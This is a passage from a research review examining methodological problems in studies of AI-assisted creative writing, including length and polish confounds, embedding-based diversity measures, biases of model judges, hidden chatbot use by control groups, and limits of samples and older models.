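Longer, smoother stories can get higher ratings for reasons that have little to do with how inventive they are. Ismayilzada and colleagues used six automatic measures to predict the creativity ratings given by the public, the models and the experts. The number of different words in a story, which mostly reflects its length, was the strongest positive predictor for the public (coefficient 0.37) and the models (0.42). The coefficient was only 0.03 for the experts, whose ratings depended most on how much a story differed from the others.

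This analysis didn't account for whether a human or an AI wrote each story. The AI stories were longer and the public liked them better, so length would look important even if people liked them for other reasons. The experts' apparent preference for more varied stories has the same weakness, since they preferred the human stories, which were also more varied. Repeating the analysis on human stories alone would help test both findings.

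Two other studies found no such effects. Annotators in *Rubric Curriculum RL* did not systematically favour longer stories, although all the stories came from one model and its variants. Terwiesch and colleagues had AI rewrite people's product ideas in its own style, but this made potential customers no keener to buy the products. Prose style presumably matters less in a product advert than in a story.

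A word limit controls for length but not for polish. To test the effect of polish, researchers could have a model correct and smooth the unaided stories without changing any events, then have readers score these versions along with the others. If the polished versions scored as well as the AI-assisted stories, the help would have improved the prose and little else. No one has yet done this, and polish probably inflates the originality ratings of AI-assisted stories somewhat. It is less of a problem for quality ratings, because readers who are asked how well written a story is should reward good sentences.

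### What an embedding responds to

Automatic diversity scores have a related problem, because an embedding reflects both a story's events and its wording. Suppose an embedding has four numbers, two for plot and two for style. One writer's story sits at (1, 0, 0.5, 0) and another's at (0, 1, 0, 0.5). They share neither plot nor style, and their cosine similarity is 0. A model then rewrites the second story in the style of the first, keeping every event, which moves it to (0, 1, 0.5, 0). The similarity is now

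$$\frac{0.5\times0.5}{1^2+0.5^2}=0.20$$

although the plots are as different as before. Another embedding might give style twice as much weight, with 1 in place of 0.5. It would put the increase at 0.50, and one that ignored style would show no change. This is why the choice of embedding matters, and why the same stories can look homogenised under one measure and not under another, as some of Jo and Raghavan's did.

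Embedding similarity can overstate or understate how alike the plots are. When a model drafts or polishes the text, its style probably makes the plots look more alike than they are. When people retell a model's plot in their own words, the embedding may miss the borrowing. Comparing plain summaries of the plots, as Thennal D K and Hatzel did, reduces both errors, and so does asking people which stories seem alike.

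Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed three earlier studies with several measures and found AI ideas less varied than human ones in all of them. The difference ranged from small to very large, but the loss of diversity is not just an artefact of one formula.

Scores for a single story's novelty deserve more suspicion. Ismayilzada and colleagues used this one:

$$\text{novelty}=2\,\lvert D_{\text{story}}-D_{\text{all}}\rvert$$

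*D* is the average distance in meaning between the main words, first within the story and then across the whole collection. The vertical bars discard the sign, so a story whose words are unusually close together, such as one that repeats "letter", "stamp" and "envelope" throughout, can score as high as one whose words are unusually far apart. Unsurprisingly, this score did not predict the experts' ratings.

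*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared seven automatic scores with readers' opinions of 200 stories. Most of the correlations lay between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index, which checks how much of a text already exists on the web, had a correlation of only 0.07 with rated creativity. One of the seven scores used embeddings, but it compared the sentences within a story, so the study did not test whether embeddings can measure how alike different people's stories are.

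### What a model judge may reward

Model judges are cheap and consistent, but consistency does not show that their scores are accurate. The three models in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study agreed with one another more closely than the members of the public did, with agreement of 0.86 or higher on every question about the stories' merits. Their scores for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness also correlated at 0.92 or higher, so the four scores together gave little more information than one alone.

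Tutone and colleagues compared 100 human stories from Reddit with 100 written by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readers rated the two sets almost equally for creativity, with averages of 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI stories. A model judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5, so its scores couldn't register any improvement in the AI stories. Its scores for the human stories correlated weakly with readers' scores for creativity (a rank correlation of 0.23) and had almost no correlation with them for surprise (0.01).

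*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) reports that earlier research found such judges favour longer answers, their own writing, text they find easy to predict, and answers in a certain position. The preference for predictable text could bias their ratings of originality.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested where that preference comes from by following two small families of models through their training. Training made the models' own stories more predictable but barely changed how much they favoured predictable stories as judges. It did make them more sensitive to the length and order of the stories they judged. The trained judges could also no longer reliably choose a story over the same words in random order when asked which was "more creative", and one of them chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. All of them reliably chose the story when asked which text was "better".

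These models had seven billion parameters. The leading models are far larger and would presumably pass. The test is still worth copying, because it takes minutes and shows whether a judge can do the job at all. In experiments on AI help, a model judge's errors will probably favour the assisted stories. This risk is smaller when the judge scores only spelling and organisation, as Jo and Raghavan's did.

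### Hidden AI use in the unaided group

An experiment can go wrong if people in the unaided group secretly use a chatbot. Doshi and Hauser asked their writers about this, and three of the 98 who were supposed to write alone admitted it. The researchers excluded those three, as planned. Others may not have admitted it, so 3% is a minimum.

Later experiments used stronger checks, such as blocking pasting and recording keystrokes. These checks can still miss participants who cheat by reading a story off a phone and typing it in, and they don't show how many people cheated undetected.

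If a share *h* of the unaided group uses AI and benefits as much as the official AI group does, the experiment will find

$$g_{\text{observed}}\approx(1-h)\,g_{\text{true}}$$

If 20% of the writers in the no-AI group secretly used AI, a true benefit of 0.34 would appear as 0.27. So hidden use probably makes the effect on ratings look smaller than it is.

The direction of the error is less certain for diversity. People in the unaided group who secretly use AI write stories that resemble the AI group's, which would normally make the experiment understate the loss of diversity. But by Nguyen and colleagues' formula, a group with a few AI-assisted stories can also be more varied than a group with none. If 20% of the unaided group secretly used AI, the invented distances used to illustrate that formula would put the group's diversity at 0.202 instead of 0.200, and the experiment would overstate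 the loss.

Dropout is a smaller worry in this case. Of the 500 people who opened Doshi and Hauser's writing study, 191 declined to take part or left before agreeing to, and only 13 left later without finishing. The early departures affect who the results apply to, but they can't have been a reaction to the AI.

### Short stories, small rewards and old models

In a story of five or eight sentences, the premise is a large part of the whole, so an AI premise probably affects both ratings and similarity more than it would in a longer work, where the writer adds much more. It is unknown whether AI drafting would have a larger or smaller effect in longer works. A long draft gives a model more chances to repeat its usual plots and become incoherent, but it also gives the writer more to change.

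People paid a flat fee have little reason to look for a better idea or rewrite an adequate draft. Their unaided stories are likely to be worse than they could be, and their AI-assisted ones closer to what the model suggested. Both would make the effects of AI look larger than they are for writers who care about the result. Jo and Raghavan's study of product pitches supports this for diversity, which fell less when people were rewarded for originality. Readers also have little incentive to take care. Sathya and colleagues paid theirs £1.25, and half of them finished the story and all the questions within four and a half minutes. Careless reading adds noise, which makes standardised effects too small.

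It is unknown whether testing people in only one session overstates or understates the effect of AI assistance. Practised users may get more from a chatbot than first-time users, or the novelty may wear off. Experiments that collect a single story from each writer also can't show whether someone's tenth AI-assisted story resembles the previous nine.

**The samples were mostly English-speaking.** All of Sathya and colleagues' readers were native English speakers, and Ismayilzada and colleagues recruited both writers and lay readers from fluent English speakers in Britain. People writing in a second language may gain more from help with wording, but they may also have more variety to lose. In other languages, the models may write better or worse, and readers may expect different things of a story. The overall direction of these effects is unknown.

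The quality results probably understate what current models can do, because some of them come from old models. In the meta-analysis, AI alone scored 0.72 standard deviations below people on creative writing, but a dozen of the effects in that comparison came from a 2023 paper by Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams that included early systems such as Alpaca and Dolly. Readers in Tutone and colleagues' study, who saw stories by models from late 2025, found almost no difference. The two results involve different readers and human writers, so comparing them doesn't measure progress exactly. Still, better models should help writers more by giving them better drafts and suggestions.

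The age of the models could bias the diversity results in either direction. Terwiesch and colleagues found that newer models produce more varied product ideas than older ones, though still less varied than people's. But Qiu, Hu and colleagues found that recent versions of freely available models produce more repetitive output on most measures.
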